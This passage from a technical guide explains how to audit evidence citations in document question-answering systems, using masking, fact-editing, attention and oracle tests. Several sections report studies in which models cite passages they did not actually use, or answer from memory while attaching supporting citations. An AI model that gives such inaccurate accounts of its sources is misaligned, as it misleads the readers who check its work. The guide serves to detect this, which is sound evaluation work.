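Page-level checking suits people who will open the PDF and look for themselves. Region-level checking, which is stricter, matters if software will highlight the boxes or if each page holds dozens of similar figures. The running example fails both checks because it cites page 6 for the headcount. If it had cited page 41 and boxed the figure there, it would pass the page-level check but still fail the region-level one, because its other box is around the southern division's row.

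She should give both results as percentages of all answerable questions, because percentages of only the correct answers can make a system that answers only the easy questions look better than it is. She should also report a margin of error. With 200 questions and a pass rate of 60%, the margin is about seven points either way, so a difference of a few points between two systems tested on that many questions is not enough for her to prefer one for its evidence.

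## Testing whether the cited evidence was used

A system can pass every check so far without having used the evidence it cites. Even if the system in the running example had cited both figures correctly, it might have recalled them and then looked for passages that contained them. To find out, an auditor has to change the document and see whether the answer changes.

### Citations chosen after the answer

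*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses "post-rationalisation" to mean settling on an answer first and then finding a document that agrees with it. Some systems do this by design, because a separate search adds the citations after the answer is finished. A system that writes its citations along with the answer may avoid this, but it isn't guaranteed to.

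They tested a system of this second kind, Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved passages:

1. The model answered a question from five Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as a name, and added it to the end of another passage.
3. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage.

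A name alone doesn't support a claim, so a model that chooses citations for their content should not cite a passage just because it contains the name. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

The last figure is hard to interpret because the model might have cited that passage again anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added the missing comparison with unaltered passages. For passages the model had already cited elsewhere, they found 79% to 90% of the new answers cited the altered passage somewhere. Without the added words, the figure was 100%, because they had selected passages the model cited.

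The comparison rate was zero for relevant but uncited passages, so the added words caused the change. The citation moved for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better, and one did slightly worse.

In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there.

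Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just be following the instruction to cite the passages, since the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. The experiment also tests only the citation, so the model could have learned about Ledger from the right article and matched words only when choosing what to cite.

### Changing a fact in the document

An auditor can test where an answer came from by changing a fact in the report and asking the question again. In the running example, she could change the revenue from 48.0 million euros to 51.2 million wherever it appears. A system that works from the report should now answer 160,000 euros per employee. If it still answers 150,000, it probably got the revenue from memory.

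Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six small open models, using text passages and changing mostly dates. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model repeated the original value even though every passage now gave a different one. The share of such claims ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four largest models attached citations to 89–100% of these claims, about as often as to claims that followed the passages.

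The rate rises as the new value gets further from the old one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved a date by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen2.5 model's answer included the false value, the one it had learned in training, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Newer and larger models may well do this more often, which would make the test harder to score.

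Abbas and colleagues first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original year in a title. Correcting this mistake lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Anyone editing a PDF could make the same mistake, because the old figure could remain in a chart label, a footnote or the hidden text behind a scanned page.

Their results also support the earlier point that a model may use the document even when it could have answered without it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. It still gave the original value for six of the 205 values it couldn't produce without passages.

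Checking only whether a passage supports a claim can't show whether the model used that passage, because a model that answers from memory can still cite a passage that supports the answer. Abbas and colleagues tried several entailment models and found that they did no better than chance at identifying claims made from memory. They take this as confirmation of the argument, but it is weak support because they ran the check on altered passages, which no longer contained the value the model claimed. The entailment models failed to detect this contradiction, so the result may mostly reflect how poor they were as checkers.

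### Hiding the cited evidence

A masking test removes the evidence instead of changing it. Xiang and colleagues ran one on DocTrace, their system for long documents. DocTrace picks the likely evidence pages from small page images. A parser cuts those pages into numbered blocks, such as paragraphs and tables. A model then writes an "evidence graph", which links the blocks it cites to intermediate results and then to the answer.

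The test has four steps:

1. Take questions the system answered correctly with cited blocks.
2. Hide the cited blocks, leave everything else unchanged and run the system again.
3. Restore them, hide the same number of uncited blocks and run the system once more.
4. Compare how often the answer changed.

In August 2026, they reported these results on MMLongBench-Doc:

| Hidden blocks | Answers tested | Answers changed |
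|---|---|---|
| Cited | 319 | 264 (82.8%) |
| Uncited | 313 | 30 (9.6%) |

DocTrace had 363 eligible correct answers, of which 319 met a "control condition" that Xiang and colleagues don't define. They also don't explain why the second test has only 313 answers. The missing answers can't account for the result. Counting all 44 answers missing from the first test as unchanged would lower its rate only to 72.7%. If the second test drew on the same 363 answers, counting all 50 missing ones as changed would raise its rate only to 22.0%.

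DocTrace's correct answers usually depend on the blocks it cites, partly because the model writes the graph before the answer and sees only the pages selected for it. Xiang and colleagues also trained it to refuse when a needed detail is absent, so hiding a block may cause a refusal even if it could have answered from memory. *CoExVQA*, which also selects a region before answering, shows a similar pattern. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports that masking the selected region sharply reduced its performance, while masking as much as 90% of the rest had little effect. A general model that reads the whole PDF and adds citations as it writes could do much worse on these tests.

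The sample also leaves out wrong answers, which may depend less on their citations. If hiding the evidence changes an answer, the answer depends on that evidence, but the model may still have reasoned badly from it. For example, hiding the evidence would also change an answer that is correct only because two misreadings cancel out.

Xiang and colleagues hid all the cited blocks at once. DocTrace's graphs cite about three blocks each on average, and hiding one essential block is enough to change an answer, so the others could be unnecessary. Hiding the blocks one at a time, as Tao and colleagues did with passages of text, would help identify the unnecessary ones.

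Hiding any part of a page might disturb a model, whatever was there. Xiang and colleagues hid uncited blocks to measure this effect, but they matched them to the cited blocks only in number. If the cited block is a large table and the uncited one is a page number, the comparison is unfair. *Evidence-RL* (2026) compares each evidence region with other regions of equal area, and *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) does the same with a random mask on photographs of the retina. For a PDF, an even better comparison would be an uncited block of the same size, type and topic, such as another division's revenue table.

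### When the answer survives

Of DocTrace's 319 answers, 55 didn't change when the cited blocks were removed. The system may still have used those blocks for some of the original answers, then found the same facts elsewhere once the blocks were gone.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such copies matter. They chose MMLongBench-Doc questions whose facts appear in more than one place. They gave four models six pages containing a copy and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then hid either the gold evidence alone or every copy they found. As a control, they hid the gold evidence for facts whose key figure or phrase appears nowhere else.

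| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with gold evidence hidden (%) | Still correct with all known copies hidden (%) | Control: still correct with the only copy hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 15.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 11.4 |

The first count applies only to the questions with copies, not to the controls. With only the gold evidence hidden, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers seem to depend very little on the document. Hiding the copies as well shows that at least 41% of its answers needed the fact. The groups are small, but the drop is large for every model.

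GPT-6.1 Sol also kept a third of its correct answers in the control, where no copy should have remained. Memory, guessing and inference from the surrounding text could all contribute. The newest model in the comparison kept the largest share of its correct answers after masking, so masking results may become harder to interpret as models improve.

Finding every copy by hand is slow, so Yuan and colleagues had software search for copies and verify them. Hiding the copies it found had 78% of the effect of hiding all the copies the researchers had annotated. Hiding every occurrence of the key figure or phrase worked at least as well, but it covered three times the area and so removed more unrelated content.

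Hiding every copy of a figure still can't show which copy the system read. An auditor could get better evidence by giving each copy a different value. If page 14 gives revenue of 51.2 million euros and page 3 gives 54.4 million, an answer of 160,000 euros per employee suggests the system used page 14, and 170,000 suggests it used page 3. The contradiction might change how the system reads the document, so this test is better suited to a few spot checks than to a whole audit.

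Some developers want to use masking to filter answers in ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues describe a method called EVICT, which hides the region a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. EVICT's developers warn that it can fail when evidence is repeated, and that it is unsuitable for questions about charts, where the answers that survive masking are mostly correct. An answer's survival is therefore a reason to look for copies of the evidence or signs that the model relied on memory, but it doesn't justify discarding the answer.

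The opposite test hides everything except the citation. *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes blacking out a page outside the cited regions and giving it back to the same model. A correct answer is a good sign only if the visible regions contain the information needed to produce it. In the original running example, the model would receive the southern division's row and a letter with no headcount. If it still answered 150,000 euros, the answer must have come from memorized figures or a guess.

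### Valid, matching and used

Xiang and colleagues also checked DocTrace's citations in two simpler ways, and readers could easily mistake any of the three scores for another.

| What the score measures | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The cited block exists | 99.5% | 3,122 citations in 1,049 evidence graphs |
| The cited pages match those that people marked | F1 of 72.5% | 813 answerable questions |
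| The answer changes when the cited blocks disappear | 82.8% | 319 correct answers |

Xiang and colleagues call the 99.5% "evidence grounding accuracy", which makes it easy to read too much into the figure. Their software checks only that each block number the model writes is on the parser's list. In the running example, the passage on page 6 would pass because it is a real passage, even though it doesn't give the headcount.

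The F1 score compares whole pages, so a citation to the wrong table on the right page still counts as a match. A match also doesn't show that the model used the cited page, and an answer can depend on a page that the annotators didn't list.

The three scores also cover different sets of answers, so multiplying them wouldn't give the share of answers that pass all three checks.

### What attention can show

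Hiding or changing evidence requires running the system again for every answer. Looking at the model's attention is quicker. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of its input when it processes a word. A large model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some heads tend to concentrate on the passage that contains the answer.

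*MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) describes a way to turn these weights into citations, which the researchers tested on Qwen3-VL-30B. They ran the model twice on each of 90 questions whose evidence they knew, once normally and once with the evidence replaced by content from another document. They scored each of the model's 1,536 attention heads by how much its attention to the evidence fell when the content changed, favouring heads that concentrate on a few places, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They also used the same questions to set thresholds for citing text and images.

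To cite evidence for a new answer, the method gives the model the document, the question and the finished answer. It averages the attention of the selected heads over each image and each stretch of text, and cites every item whose average exceeds the threshold. If none does, it cites the item with the highest average.

The table compares this method with asking the same model to name the evidence. The 608 test questions come from the same collection of 20 documents as the first 90.

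| Type of evidence | F1 from prompting | F1 from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.485 | 0.596 |
| Images | 0.617 | 0.776 |
| Text and images together | 0.493 | 0.582 |

Reading the attention took 2.2 seconds per question, compared with 15.7 seconds for prompting. On text, the attention method was less accurate than GPT-5.4, despite the abstract's claim that it matches GPT-5.4. With a search tool to narrow down the document, it reached an F1 of 0.665, while GPT-5.4 reached 0.888 with the same search tool and captions in place of images. The attention method did better on images. It needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial systems.

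These scores show that attention can help locate evidence, but not that the model used that evidence to produce an answer. The researchers supplied the answers and compared the citations with gold evidence. A model that receives "150,000 euros" along with the report may attend to the revenue table because it fits the answer, which is much like choosing a citation after answering. Selecting heads by swapping the evidence doesn't solve this, because the researchers measured the swap's effect on attention, not on the answer.

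Altering the model's internal state can give stronger evidence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B adds a citation. They ran the model on simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to cite.

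The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the process that determines whether a model cites a document can run alongside the one that produces its answer. They didn't trace how the model produced its answers, though, so they couldn't check how far the two processes overlap. The irrelevant documents also appear to have been about other subjects, so matching the name would have been enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would have been a harder test.

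An auditor with an open model can best use attention to decide what to test. If the system cites page 14 but its attention concentrates on page 3, she can change the revenue figure on page 3 alone and see whether the answer changes to match.

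## Finding the step that fails

The stage scores show where a system's output is wrong, but the step with the lowest score isn't always the one most worth repairing. A system that places its boxes badly, for example, might answer no better with correct boxes. An oracle test replaces a step's output with the correct output, which can show how many more correct answers a repair would bring. The idea is an old one for systems with several components. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) mentions earlier work in which researchers replaced individual components with human input to measure how much each component's errors mattered.

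### How the oracle test works

The auditor asks the same questions four times and does more of the work each time:

| The system receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The whole document | Find the pages, find the evidence on them, read it and work out the answer |
| Only the gold pages | Find the evidence, read it and work out the answer |
| The gold pages and regions | Read the evidence and work out the answer |
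| The gold pages, regions and facts | Work out the answer |

If A₀, A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the accuracies in these four settings, the gains are:

pages: A₁ − A₀

regions: A₂ − A₁

facts: A₃ − A₂

The errors left in the last setting come from calculation, from misunderstanding the question, or from mistakes in the gold evidence or the grading.

Suppose page 41 of the annual report in the running example gives two headcounts, 320 for this year and 375 for last year. The system divides by the wrong one and answers 128,000 euros per employee. If it answers correctly when given only pages 14 and 41, something elsewhere in the report probably misled it. If it answers correctly only after the auditor marks the regions, it probably picked the wrong figure on the page. If it fails even when given both facts, it miscalculated or misunderstood the question.

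The auditor should keep the original page numbers when she removes pages, and count both the answers that become wrong and those that become right. In the original running example the answer was already correct, so accuracy can't improve and she should compare the citations instead. If the system still boxes the southern division's row when given only the two gold pages, the length of the report wasn't the cause.

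### DocScope's oracle test

Feng and colleagues ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL-235B and Ministral3-8B. For all four models, the facts raised answer accuracy the most, and the regions added little beyond the pages.

The gold pages alone raised accuracy by 11.6 points for Qwen3-VL-235B and 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen had more to gain because it had missed more of the gold pages by itself. With the gold pages, regions and facts all supplied, Sonnet reached 92.0% and Ministral3-8B 78.6%. Sonnet had started at about 70%, so the regions and facts together must have added roughly 17 points, about four times as much as the pages.

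Feng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is fact extraction (reading the evidence and turning it into accurate statements). They attribute the remaining errors to the models' reasoning ability. For Sonnet, some of the last 8% may be grading errors, since their answer judge's grades differ from people's on 2.7% of answers.

### What the gold facts give away

The large gain from facts doesn't show that the models misread the page, because the facts do several jobs at once.

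The annotators wrote down only the facts each question needed. Giving a model these facts removes the need to pick out which of the 40 numbers in a table are relevant. The facts also show how the annotator understood the question, for instance whether "employees" includes part-time staff.

Sometimes the gold facts are close to the answer itself. DocScope's questions have five gold facts on average, and the average answer is about five tokens long. In a simple lookup, one of the facts is the answer. If the question is how many charts a report contains and the facts list each chart separately, the model only has to count them. This may be why Ministral3-8B, a small model that scored 36.2% with the whole document, nearly matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided 78.9% once it had the facts.

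The gain from each step also depends on the order in which the steps are supplied. The facts already contain most of the useful information in the pages and regions, so if an auditor supplied the facts first, the pages and regions would probably add almost nothing. The gains therefore don't show how much of the failure each step causes.

Most of Sonnet's errors seem to have occurred after it had the right pages. It is still unclear whether it misread the evidence or chose the wrong evidence to read. An auditor could test this by giving it the gold facts mixed with an equal number of true but irrelevant facts from the same pages. If accuracy stays high, Sonnet can select the right facts once someone has read them correctly, so misreading is the more likely problem. If accuracy drops back towards its level with pages alone, the more likely problem is selection.

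### Regions as pictures instead of coordinates

Feng and colleagues supplied the gold regions as box coordinates written into the prompt. A model can benefit from these only if it can match them to the right part of the image, and many models handle coordinates badly. The small gain could therefore mean that the models couldn't use the coordinates.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *SciEGQA* by cropping the gold regions from the page and giving models the images. Their benchmark has 1,623 questions about 80 scientific papers, and they have since added newer models, including two from DocScope's oracle test.

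| Model | Whole document (%) | Gold pages (%) | Crops of the gold regions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.4 | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 43.0 | 69.7 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 40.3 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.0 | 68.5 | 74.3 |

For 11 of the 12 models tested without extra training, cropped regions added 1 to 7 points over gold pages. That is somewhat more than DocScope's results suggest, but much less than the 24 points that gold pages added to Sonnet's accuracy on these papers. On DocScope, gold pages added only 4 points to Sonnet's accuracy. The documents, questions and input settings all differ between benchmarks, so an auditor can't assume that a gain measured on one will hold for her own documents.

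Crops can cut off a heading or caption that the reader needs. In *Loud and Clear*, Jo, Jang and Mo (2026) gave Qwen3.6-35B the same gold pages in several formats, keeping the total amount of image data equal. On SciEGQA, crops scored 81.5% and whole pages 80.0%. On questions from ViDoRe V3, crops scored 51.6% and whole pages 55.2%. When Jo and colleagues instead left the gold regions in place and painted everything else white, accuracy rose on both, by 2.0 and 0.8 points. That makes whitening a better region oracle than cropping, though the second gain is small. *HierDoc* (2026) reports a similar pattern with regions selected by a trained model. Adding crops to full pages raised accuracy by a relative 5.5%, while replacing the pages with crops and their text lowered it by the same proportion.

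### Why poor citations may cost few answers

Region grounding was the weakest stage in DocScope, yet supplying the correct regions hardly improved the answers. Both can be true because a model usually works out its answer from the page rather than from the box, and writes the box's coordinates along the way, so bad coordinates needn't affect the answer. When Sonnet received only the gold pages, its answers improved even though its region score fell.

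In another experiment, Yu and colleagues made the answer depend on the boxes. They had each model draw boxes on the gold pages, then gave Qwen3.5-27B only the boxed regions to answer from. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's boxes, Qwen answered just 19.3% of the questions correctly, whereas Sonnet had answered 68.5% from the whole pages. Sonnet must have been able to read far more evidence than it could mark with boxes. Qwen's accuracy also fell with its own boxes, from 69.7% on whole pages to 51.3%.

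A low region score matters much more for answers when a system zooms in on its own boxes than when it keeps the whole page in view, but it matters to a reader in both cases.

Page citations can be misleading in the same way. When Ma and colleagues gave four open models only the gold pages of CiteVQA's single documents, answer scores rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points out of 100. Qwen3.5-27B gained the most, from 79.3 to 84.6, although it had cited only about half the gold pages when given the whole document. If it had missed the other half, the gold pages should have helped far more. The small gain fits the earlier suspicion that this model often reads the right page but writes the wrong number, though it could also have answered from memory or from facts repeated on other pages.

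Ma and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that difficulty finding the evidence limits how well models answer. The support for this is stronger on questions that come with several documents, only one of which contains the evidence. Giving the models just that document raised their scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points.

### Newer models with the right pages

Sourati and colleagues ran a shorter oracle test on newer models in October 2026. They compared the gold pages with the whole PDF and with three pages chosen by a search tool.

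| Model | Gold pages (%) | All pages (%) | Three retrieved pages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 74.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 56.0 | 59.4 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 53.2 | 66.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 60.8 |
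| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1 | 28.2 | 37.1 |

Claude Opus 5.5 falls 18.3 points short of full marks even when given the right pages, and loses only another 2.6 points when it has to work through the whole document, so better searching would help it little. By contrast, MUSE Glimmer 30B matches Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the right pages but loses more than 20 points without them.

These gaps understate the difficulty of searching because they include VELD-QA's single-page chart questions, which require no search for the right page. In the all-pages setting, Sourati and colleagues split documents of more than eight pages into batches and had the model combine its findings from each batch, a step that can add errors. GPT-5.4, which they tested separately, scored 6.6 points lower on the chart questions with "all pages" than with "retrieved pages", although both settings gave it the same single page. Something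 other than searching must have caused that drop, perhaps the different instructions.

An input limit can also look like a search failure. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (2026) describes a cap of 50 page images per request. If a document is longer, the model never receives the pages after the cap, and better search would not recover them.

### Missing pages and distracting pages

A system that answers from retrieved pages can fail because the search tool missed a gold page or because the extra pages led the model to a wrong answer. Sourati and colleagues separated these causes by checking whether the three retrieved pages included all the gold ones. They left out the single-page chart questions.

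When the search found every gold page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra were only 1.9 to 4.2 points less accurate than in the gold-page setting. The gap was 35 to 39 points when the search missed at least one gold page, so these models need a better search tool.

The Gemini 2.5 models, by contrast, often misread the correct page. Even with every gold page among the three, Flash scored 25.9 points lower than with the gold pages alone, and Pro 19.9 points lower. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it, so the page score alone would not reveal the mistake.

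### Misreading, or an unreadable image

VELD-QA also isolates reading better than DocScope's facts do. Sourati and colleagues added the annotators' transcriptions of the tables to the gold pages, so the model still has to pick the right cells but no longer has to read them from an image.

The transcriptions raised accuracy on table questions by 13.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 14.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On tables from financial reports, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5%, while on tables from academic documents it rose only 5.7 points. Choosing the table for the model removes part of the task, since a page may hold several. But a 41-point gain is hard to explain unless GPT-5.4 was misreading the financial tables, or at least losing track of their rows and columns.

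The annotators' written descriptions of the evidence gave GPT-5.4 a smaller gain on tables, 5.6 points. Sourati and colleagues checked whether the descriptions leaked the answers. Accuracy was only 16.6% with the descriptions but not the document, and the descriptions largely contained the answer for 2.4% of questions.

Some reading errors come from the image settings rather than the model. A multimodal model converts each image into visual tokens, and fine print is lost when there are too few. When Jo and colleagues kept the gold pages and the model fixed and raised the limit from about 1,000 visual tokens per question to 32,000, accuracy on SciEGQA rose from 65.7% to 81.0%. An auditor working at the lower limit might have wrongly attributed those 15 points of errors to the model. Part of the gain did not come from sharper print, because enlarging an already blurred page also helped.

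The gold-page test is therefore worth repeating with larger images, and again with the text of the pages. *PILAR* (2026) reports that, on questions classed as visual, gold pages scored 26.4 as text and 18.6 as images. The extracted text contained the answer for about 74% of these questions, but in about 48% the answer was there and the model still failed. So supplying text won't fix every reading problem, and it leaves out values that appear only as the height of a bar.

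### What a more thorough search costs

Some systems try to close the gap to the gold pages by searching again, checking their answers or passing the question between specialised agents over several rounds. Sourati and colleagues tested six of these systems with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. The table gives results for four, with gains and costs relative to a single answer from three retrieved pages.

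| System | Gain, all questions (points) | Gain, table questions (points) | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoc | 3.5 | 8.0 | 20 times |
| MDocAgent | 2.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 times |
| DocLens | 2.1 | 6.5 | 66 times |
| LAD-RAG | 1.3 | 4.8 | 5 times |
| Gold pages, for comparison | 4.5 | 10.2 | Lowest of all |

The overall gains for DocLens and LAD-RAG are small enough that they could be due to chance. The other two systems, DocAgent and a text-based agent called MADQA BM25-MLLM, scored 4.5 and 12.9 points below the single answer. Sourati and colleagues explain that the text-based agent misses values plotted in charts.

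The last row shows roughly how much perfect page selection helps. For GPT-5.4 the gain is 4.5 points, so paying 66 times as much to search more thoroughly makes little sense. Most of SimpleDoc's cost comes from summarising every page in advance, which would matter less to a company that asks many questions about the same report.

MDocAgent's gain on tables probably owes little to finding better pages, because it works from three retrieved pages, just like the single answer. But it reads the text as well as the images and checks its intermediate answers. It also ran with some extended reasoning, which the other systems didn't have. The comparison can't show which of these differences helped.

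### Reading the errors by hand

An oracle test measures the size of a problem, but someone has to read individual responses to see what went wrong. Feng and colleagues reviewed nearly 200 errors from the four models in their oracle test. They classified each error by the stage where the evidence chain broke and as one of seven types.

| Stage where the chain broke | Most common types of error |
|---|---|
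| Pages | Evidence location, 56.1% |
| Regions | Evidence location, 32.7%; perception, 30.8% |
| Facts | Perception, 76.5% |
| Answer | Misinterpreted question, 30.3%; reasoning or calculation, 27.3% |

In a location error, the model misses the evidence or picks the wrong evidence, such as a neighbouring row. In a perception error, it misreads text, a table or a chart. The other error types are invented evidence, distracting evidence, and wrongly answering or refusing a question.

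Each percentage is a share of the errors at one stage, so the table doesn't show which stage fails most often. Some of the results also follow largely from the definitions. An error belongs to the fact stage if the model had the right page and region but stated the fact wrongly, and misreading is the obvious way for that to happen. The 76.5% is therefore weak support for the claim that perception is the main bottleneck overall. The result at the answer stage is more informative, because misunderstood questions, which better arithmetic wouldn't fix, were about as common as faulty reasoning.

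Assigning an error to one stage can also hide errors in other stages. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses an image-captioning system that produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. The object detector reported a blender with low confidence, and the language component turned the word into an implausible sentence. Both contributed to the error, and repairing either one might have prevented it. In a document system, a model might miss page 41 and also be unable to read the table on it. A reviewer would record that the model missed the page, and would discover the reading error only after someone fixed the search.

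Fifty errors are enough to start a private audit. The auditor should note every fault in each response, not only the first, and then rerun the same questions with the gold pages to see which faults remain.

### Choosing the next test

The table below matches common score patterns with their likely causes. Before using it, the auditor should check that the system's citations are readable. If a system fits several rows, it makes sense to start with the earliest step and retest after each repair.

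| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low page recall; gold pages improve the answers a lot | The system doesn't find the evidence | Check whether the search tool returned every gold page, and whether an input limit cut any off |
| Low page recall; gold pages barely improve the answers | Wrong page numbers, repeated facts or answers from memory | Subtract gold page numbers from cited ones; search for copies; ask without the document |
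| High page recall; removing the other pages improves the answers | Distraction by irrelevant pages | Put the other pages back a few at a time |
| Low region score; correct facts | Badly written coordinates | Ask for boxes around page headings, and ask the system to name the row it cites |
| Low region score; facts taken from the wrong row or column | The system chooses the wrong evidence on the page | Whiten everything outside the gold regions |
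| Good regions; facts that contradict the page | Misreading, or images that are too small | Enlarge the pages, then add a transcription |
| Good regions; needed facts missing from the output | The system omits facts or doesn't recognise that it needs them | Ask it to list the required facts first; mix gold facts with irrelevant ones |
| Correct facts; wrong answer | Faulty calculation or a misunderstood question | Supply only the facts, and ask the system to restate the question |
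| Good scores at every stage; hiding the cited evidence doesn't change the answer | Repeated facts, memory or guessing | Hide every copy, or change the figure throughout the document |

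## Training and designing systems to give better evidence

Once an auditor has found the weak step, a developer can redesign the system or retrain its model. Many recent document systems use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, software gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and training favours the responses that score above the group's average. Suppose it writes four responses to the question about revenue per employee:

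| Answer | Evidence | Reward for the answer alone | Reward with 0.7 for the answer and 0.3 for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Unsound | 1 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | Sound | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Unsound | 0 | 0 |

If the reward depends only on the answer, training favours the second response as strongly as the first and discourages the third despite its sound evidence. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* that such a reward doesn't penalise lucky guesses. It may still indirectly encourage a model to read the right page, because doing so makes a correct answer more likely, but it doesn't encourage the model to cite that page.

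Adding the evidence to the reward helps only to a limited extent. The group's average is 0.5 in both columns, so the badly supported answer, at 0.7, is still above average and becomes more likely. It falls below average only if the average exceeds 0.7, for example when all four answers are right and at least one has sound evidence.

### How DocTrace builds its chain

DocTrace, the system from the masking test, is based on Qwen3-VL-8B and works in four steps:

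1. **Choose pages.** The model sees every page as a small image, 512 pixels on its longer side, and lists the pages likely to hold the evidence.
2. **Parse them.** Separate software divides the chosen pages into blocks and records each block's type, position and content.
3. **Build the graph.** The model sees the chosen pages again at 1,568 pixels, with every block outlined and labelled. It writes "data" nodes, which each cite and summarise a block, and "derived" nodes, which list the earlier nodes they follow from.
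4. **Answer.** The model writes its answer from the graph.

For the running example, a good graph would have three nodes:

| Node | Based on | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The revenue table on page 14 | The northern division's revenue was 48.0 million euros |
| 2 | The headcount paragraph on page 41 | The division had 320 employees |
| 3 | Nodes 1 and 2 | Revenue per employee was 150,000 euros |

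A reader can work back from the last node to the two pages. The system is also faster because it reads only a few pages at full size. Xiang and colleagues report 7.3 seconds per question, compared with 15.0 when the original model reads the whole document.

Training the system required example graphs, which existing datasets don't have. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, and GPT-5.5 discarded those with insufficient evidence, faulty logic or a wrong answer. But if a figure appears on two pages and the example cites only one, training can penalise the model for citing the other.

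### What DocTrace's rewards favour

After the model had learned to imitate these examples, Xiang and colleagues trained it further with two rewards. The first, for choosing pages, is a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall:

reward = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

A chosen page also gets partial credit if it is near a missed gold page, with less credit the farther away it is. If being one page off earned half credit, choosing pages 14 and 40 in the running example would score 0.75, compared with 1 for pages 14 and 41.

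There is a good argument for partial credit in training. About 71% of the answerable questions used to train this step have a single evidence page. With exact matching, a response that picks one wrong page for such a question scores zero, whether that page is one page away from the right one or fifty. When every response in a group scores the same, the model learns nothing from that group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, recommends graded rewards for this reason.

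But a neighbouring page is a poor substitute when the aim is to check the answer. Page 40 doesn't give the headcount, so it helps neither the reader nor the model, which sees only the chosen pages in its later steps. Choosing a nearby page shows at most that the model found the right section or miscounted by one. *DocR1* (2025) describes a stricter reward, an F1 score on the evidence pages with no credit for neighbours. Training DocTrace with each reward would show whether partial credit helps it find the exact page.

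The partial credit applies only to choosing pages, and the reader sees the blocks cited in the graph. These fall under the second reward:

reward = 0.3 × graph score + 0.7 × answer score

The graph score depends on whether the cited blocks match the example's (55%), whether the graph is complete without being padded (20%), whether it is well formed (15%), and whether its links match the example's (10%). Because the graph score has a weight of 0.3, citing the right blocks is worth about a sixth of the total (0.3 × 0.55). A correct answer with a well-formed graph that cites only wrong blocks earns at least 0.745, while a wrong answer with a perfect graph earns 0.3. None of the four parts is described as checking whether a node's summary agrees with the block it cites, so a misread figure may not lower the score unless it makes the answer wrong.

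### Better answers with the same page score

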